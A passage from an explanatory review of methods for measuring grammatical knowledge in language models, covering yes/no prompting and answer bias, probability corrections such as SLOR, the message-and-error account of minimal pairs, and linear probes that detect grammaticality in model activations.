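| Ide and colleagues | "Yes" must be likelier for the good sentence | One random order | Yes/no |
| Pasternak | Right answers must outweigh wrong ones | Both orders combined | Forced choice |

In the first two experiments, the method that did worse was the one whose scoring didn't remove the model's bias. Pasternak removed the bias from both methods, and forced choice still did better, as it tends to with people. But Pasternak's sentences are good or bad only in context, and seeing both versions shows the model what to compare. The model may not need that help to spot a simple agreement error.

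Another possible explanation for Song and colleagues' result, also from Pasternak, is that a model may not use the same knowledge to interpret text as to produce it. Asking for judgments would then test something like comprehension, while measuring probabilities would test something like production, and neither would be the single correct measure of what the model knows. This would explain why both methods can be accurate yet agree so little, but nobody has yet shown that models work this way.

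### What a "yes" stands for

Not all models have the bias toward "yes" that Dentella and colleagues found. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions were about whether people in short stories had acted wrongly, not about grammar, but the method applies to any yes/no question.

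Huang and colleagues asked each question in opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Suppose a model's answers amount to "wrong" 49% of the time with the first wording and 71% with the second:

judgment = (0.49 + 0.71) / 2 = 0.60

habit = (0.49 − 0.71) / 2 = −0.11

The average of the two wordings estimates how often the model judges the act wrong. Half the difference between them measures how far the model leans toward "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). This lean averaged −0.11 in the experiment, and every model leaned toward "no" in every language.

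Dentella and colleagues asked only whether sentences were correct. If they had also asked whether the same sentences were incorrect, they could have distinguished a habit of saying "yes" from a real tendency to accept bad sentences. A model with only the habit would have answered "yes" to both questions for many sentences.

Negative questions cause a different problem, because "yes" in reply to "Do you not agree?" can mean "I agree" or "I don't agree", and languages differ in which meaning is usual. Huang and colleagues had the models answer in a full sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge what the whole sentence meant. Interpreting the first word by a fixed rule gave a different result from that judgment in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

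The exact wording mattered even within English. After "Don't you think…?", the models nearly always used "yes" to agree with the idea in the question. After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", they did so only 22% of the time. The full sentences gave much the same judgments whether the question was negative or not, so mostly only the "yes" or "no" had changed. A researcher who asks "Isn't this sentence grammatical?" and counts only the first word could easily score a right answer as wrong.

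### When only the answers are available

Asking is often the only option with commercial models. OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Hu and colleagues argued for using probabilities but tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only by asking. Leivada and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's restrictions, and suspect that companies withhold probabilities because these would reveal too much about the training data.

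Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial ones don't provide the probabilities they needed. Their largest had 405 billion parameters, and Pasternak's, also open, had 35 billion. Both found that asking works better with larger models, which is encouraging for anyone who has to test a commercial model this way. But without the model's probabilities, nobody outside the company can check whether a model that answers wrongly still gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

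Researchers can roughly estimate a model's probability of answering "yes" by repeating the question. If it says "yes" seven times out of ten, the probability is probably somewhere near 0.7, provided that the software picks answers at random according to the model's own probabilities. Dentella and colleagues' ten repetitions could be used this way as well as to measure stability, but ten answers reveal only large differences. To have an 80% chance of telling a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.93, a researcher would need about 2,200 answers for each sentence. With an open model, a single run gives both probabilities exactly.

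## The dispute over sentence probability and grammaticality, from 2024

In 2024, Leivada and colleagues objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing a better version of it. They also proposed a test for models, arguing that if a model's probabilities reflect grammar, some surprisal threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### Looking for a cut-off

They searched for such a cut-off in the surprisals that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had published with their sentence pairs. The best one they could find classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. Both models had scored far higher on the pairs, and about the same when Dentella and colleagues asked them directly whether sentences were grammatical.

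The team then did the same with the 13 open models from Hu and Frank's experiment. The best cut-offs reached between 55% and 61% accuracy, both on Dentella's sentences and on BLiMP. Even these figures are overestimates, because the team chose each cut-off using the correct answers for the same sentences that the cut-off was used to classify.

Leivada and colleagues suggest that models may find grammatical sentences less surprising simply because such sentences are more common in their training text. Defenders of minimal pairs say that comparing two similar sentences is necessary to keep word frequency and meaning from affecting the result. Leivada and colleagues think these defenders are admitting the problem, since surprisal measures only how likely a sentence is to occur.

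No model could meet their demand if it is taken literally, for the reason Marvin and Linzen gave in 2018. But that argument depends on extremely long sentences, and the sentences in these tests were short.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

Researchers had been trying to turn probability into a better measure of acceptability since well before 2024. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced it in 2012 for another purpose, and Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin applied it to acceptability in 2017:

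SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words alone)) / number of tokens

P(words alone) is the product of the tokens' frequencies in ordinary text, ignoring their order. Subtracting its logarithm removes the penalty for rare words, and dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length. Here is an example with made-up surprisals in bits, counting each word as one token:

| Sentence | Surprisal in the model | Surprisal of the words alone | SLOR |
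|---|---|---|---|
| The students like this teacher | 28 | 46 | 3.6 |
| The students like these teacher | 32 | 46 | 2.8 |
| The jockeys antagonize this reformist | 59 | 77 | 3.6 |
| The jockeys antagonize these reformist | 62 | 77 | 3.0 |

No surprisal cut-off separates the good sentences from the bad ones, because the good sentence about jockeys has a much higher surprisal than the bad one about students. A SLOR cut-off of 3.3 sorts all four sentences correctly. The surprisals are made up, but they follow the pattern that White and Arase found in real models.

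Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes how the 2017 team tested the correction. They took well-formed sentences in several languages, created flawed ones by machine-translating sentences into another language and back, and asked people online to rate them. With corrections like SLOR, their best network's scores correlated at 0.53 with the average ratings. By 2020, BERT and a similar model reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a different score that corrected only for length.

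These correlations are compatible with the failure of the cut-offs. Translating a sentence back and forth can spoil its word choice and meaning as well as its grammar, and all three affect both probability and people's ratings. Lau, Clark and Lappin also treated acceptability as a matter of degree, so they did not need a cut-off between good and bad sentences.

SLOR makes the same correction for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, fitted the correction to each model instead:

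score = (p − β × u + γ) / number of tokens

Here p is the model's log probability for the sentence and u is the log probability of the words alone. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. The team chose the values of β and γ that best predicted people's ratings of sentences from a linguistics journal, then tested them on sentences not used for fitting. The study used 1,450 sentences in total, with Pythia and OPT models of many sizes.

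For the two largest Pythia models, the fitted score's correlation with people's ratings was 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than that of uncorrected log probability. The ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.86, and the fitted score closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and that level. These figures imply correlations of about 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for the fitted score.

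SLOR corrected too much for both word frequency and length. The best β was below 1 for every model and lower for larger models, which better predict rare words from their context. The best γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. For example, a γ of 10 adds 2 to the score of a 5-token sentence and 0.5 to that of a 20-token sentence. Changing β alone helped little or not at all.

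Even the fitted score matched people's judgments much less closely than those judgments matched one another, so length and word frequency are only part of the problem.

### Messages and errors

Sentences also differ in how likely anyone is to want to say them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use this to explain why pairs work and cut-offs don't. In their account, a writer has a message m and puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

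P(s) = sum over messages of P(m) × [P(correct | m) × P(s | m, correct) + P(error | m) × P(s | m, error)]

They assume that each message has only one correct wording. They also assume that writers make an error with a small probability, ε, and that there are K possible errors, all equally likely. A grammatical sentence then nearly always comes from its own message without an error. An ungrammatical one usually comes from a single error in expressing the message of a similar grammatical sentence. This gives:

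P(good sentence) ≈ P(its message)

P(bad sentence) ≈ P(its intended message) × ε / K

Taking logarithms and subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference between the two sentences:

difference ≈ log P(message of good) − log P(message of bad) + log(K / ε)

In a true minimal pair, both sentences have the same message, so the first two terms cancel, leaving log(K / ε). If writers make an error in 1% of sentences and there are 10 possible errors, K / ε is 1,000. The good sentence is then 1,000 times as probable as the bad one, a difference of about 10 bits.

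The messages don't cancel between sentences from different pairs. Suppose a model gives these surprisals, with a difference of 10 bits in every pair:

| Good / bad sentence | Good (bits) | Bad (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks / bark | 20 | 30 |
| The tailor sneezes / sneeze | 35 | 45 |
| The bassoonist reconsiders / reconsider | 50 | 60 |

The model gets all three pairs right. But "The bassoonist reconsiders" has a higher surprisal than "The dog bark" and "The tailor sneeze", and the best surprisal cut-off classifies only four of the six sentences correctly. Similarly, weighing a truck before and after loading gives the weight of its cargo, but no single weight separates loaded trucks from empty ones.

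An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is much more common. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". These had lower surprisal on average than the other five, but "The moon emerge" had lower surprisal than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People mostly write about one moon. If that message were 4,000 times as probable as the one about several moons, and an error made a sentence 1,000 times less probable, "The moon emerge" would still be four times as probable as "The moons emerge".

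Hu and colleagues conclude that loosely matched pairs can make models look worse at grammar than they are. One set of examples from a linguistics journal pairs "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck, so comparing their probabilities reveals little about grammar.

### Three predictions on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including those in BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and two models trained on Chinese.

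They first predicted that the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences would rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both depend on the same message. The correlation was strong in both languages, and it generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. The team measured similarity with another network, which represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. This result only weakly supports their account, because two sentences that share nearly all their words should have similar probabilities under almost any theory.

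The second prediction was that pairs with a larger difference in log probability would also have a larger difference in people's ratings. This is a better test because the ratings don't come from the models, and the prediction held in both languages. In English, the correlation again weakened as the paired sentences became less similar in meaning, but in Chinese it did not clearly do so. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English, and those pairs varied less in similarity. The network that measured Chinese meanings may also have been less accurate.

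Finally, they predicted that probability might do poorly at separating good sentences from bad ones once the pairs were broken up. They measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example with the dog, the tailor and the bassoonist, the good sentence scores higher in six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67.

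The models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs, but the AUC for the pooled English sentences never exceeded 0.75. Of the five scores Hu and colleagues tried, SLOR and the average log probability per token worked best, but even these overlapped a great deal between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The third result is not a strict test either, because the account allows for poor separation but doesn't require it, and Leivada and colleagues had already reported poor separation. But the argument does weaken their objection, because even a model that predicted English text perfectly would have no reliable probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The lack of one therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn grammar.

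### When the assumptions fail

Writers produce "The key to the cabinets are" far more often than they scramble the words of a sentence, so a model that predicts text well should give the scrambled version a much lower probability. The difference in probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair therefore partly measures how common the error is. A small difference may mean that people often make the mistake rather than that the model has learned the rule poorly.

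Some messages also lead to more errors than others. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with three nested clauses as a possible example. Suppose that writers leave out the same verb in half of all attempts at such a sentence and make no other errors. The grammatical and ungrammatical versions would then be equally probable, so even a perfect model of the text would do no better than chance at telling them apart. This could help explain why the davinci models did poorly on center embedding even when sentences were compared in pairs.

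It can also be hard to tell whether a pair is minimal. Hu and colleagues treat "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" as a minimal pair in their example because they differ by one change. But their definition also requires the bad sentence to be a likely attempt at the same message, and "The moon emerge" is more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges". "The moons emerges" is also only one change away from "The moon emerges", so with the numbers used above, it too would be about four times as probable as "The moons emerge". Researchers therefore have to consider what a reader would take the bad sentence to mean, as well as how many words differ.

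Models almost always write grammatical sentences, which seems odd if their probabilities can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this tension. Part of the explanation may be that a model writing a sentence only has to choose between words that could follow the same text, which is more like comparing two closely matched sentences than judging unrelated ones.

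Hu and colleagues also reject the idea that a fair comparison must give people and models the same test. Nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube, they say, and a test for language models should suit what they do, which is predict text. This is a good reason to compare pairs of sentences, but it doesn't fully answer the original objection. People can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, and the probability of a string doesn't provide that judgment. Hu and colleagues' account also describes how people produce text, and a model could imitate that text without anything inside it that corresponds to "grammatical".

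### Reading grammaticality from a model's activity

In 2026, two teams used linear probes to look for a sign of grammaticality inside the models. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as grammatical if the total is above a fixed value.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained their probes on 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and a damaged copy of each. A program made each copy by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighboring ones. Deletion, for example, turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". The probe's only input was the model's activity at the last token, usually a period or question mark. The six models were base models with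 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The team then tested the probes on sentences written for other purposes. On BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, the probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than average log probability per token did. They also chose the right sentence more often in BLiMP's pairs. Although trained only on English, the probes usually worked better than probability in other languages too. The table gives the AUC for the largest and smallest models the team tested on these languages.

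| Language | Gemma 2 9B, probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe | Llama 3.2 1B, probability | Llama 3.2 1B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Probability was still better than the probe at choosing between the two sentences of a Dutch pair. For Gemma, probability was right 86% of the time and the probe 84%, and the gap was wider for the three other models. This is what one would expect from Hu and colleagues' account, since comparing sentences within a pair removes most of what makes probability unreliable.

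The probes measured more than sentence probability. Across the three English benchmarks, the rank correlation between probe scores and sentence probabilities was between 0.09 and 0.47. Also giving a probe the sentence's log probability did not consistently improve it.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The nurse carried the tray" and "The tray carried the nurse" (an invented example). The probes were worse than sentence probability at picking out the plausible sentence, as expected if they respond mainly to grammar rather than to oddness in general.

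The damaged sentences are cruder than most real mistakes, so the probe could have learned to detect garbled text instead of grammatical errors. Its success on BLiMP, where the ungrammatical sentence often differs from the grammatical one by a single word form, makes this less likely. Some of the damaged sentences may also have been strange but grammatical. A language model classified about 94% of the 5,000 it checked as ungrammatical.

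### Separating grammaticality from probability by design

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

direction = average for grammatical − average for ungrammatical

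To classify a new sentence, the probe multiplies the sentence's activity by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. The direction is then (2, 1). A new sentence with activity (1, −1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

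Li and Kim trained the probes on linguists' example sentences and tested them on BLiMP's 67 sets. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it scored significantly higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for the largest Qwen3 model.

They then tested directly whether the probes relied on probability, by fitting new probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, each taken from the extreme 20% of the range. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and so done badly on new sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and in some models it rose.

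Separating grammaticality from other causes of acceptability was harder. Li and Kim also fitted probes to differences in plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to imagine, and these probes succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar sets. In an earlier experiment, probes fitted to one grammatical contrast had succeeded on 55.9% of the grammar tests, so grammar overlapped only a little with the other properties.

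Li and Kim removed the overlap by subtracting from each grammar direction the part it shared with the other properties, and the probes worked almost as well as before. When they instead subtracted the part shared with other grammar probes, performance fell to about chance. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general signal of grammaticality, distinct from plausibility and truth.

In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes classified only about 67% of individual English sentences correctly. That is higher than the 55–61% that Leivada and colleagues got from their best surprisal cut-offs, and the probe's cut-off was fixed in advance. However, the sentences and models were different, and the 67% figure excludes unsuccessful probes.

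When Li and Kim compared pairs, probability was up to 13.4 points more accurate than the probe in small models, while the probe was up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. In nearly all the models, each method did better on some types of contrast, so a researcher who used only one would miss some of what a model had learned.

Katzir had called the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. The probes are good evidence against this. But they don't fully meet the demand that models be judged like people, because a researcher has to build the probe and choose its training sentences, while a speaker can give a judgment directly.

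### Does the model use the signal?

Wei and colleagues' experiment with BERT left open whether the model used the information their probes found. The same question arises here, since Li and Kim say that the signal of grammaticality may not reach a model's output and that its causal role has yet to be shown.

Researchers could test this by changing the model's internal activity, as they have already done by adding directions calculated in the same way as Li and Kim's. If pushing a model toward the "ungrammatical" side made it write more errors, or weakened its preference for the good sentence in a pair, the signal would have some effect on its predictions. Neither team reports such an experiment.

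If errors tend to occur together, as they might in a hurried forum post, a signal of grammaticality could help a model predict more errors after the first. Li and Kim don't know whether training text has this pattern, but Sinha and colleagues' experiments with ungrammatical contexts suggest that models can use it, though perhaps not through the general signal that the probes detect.
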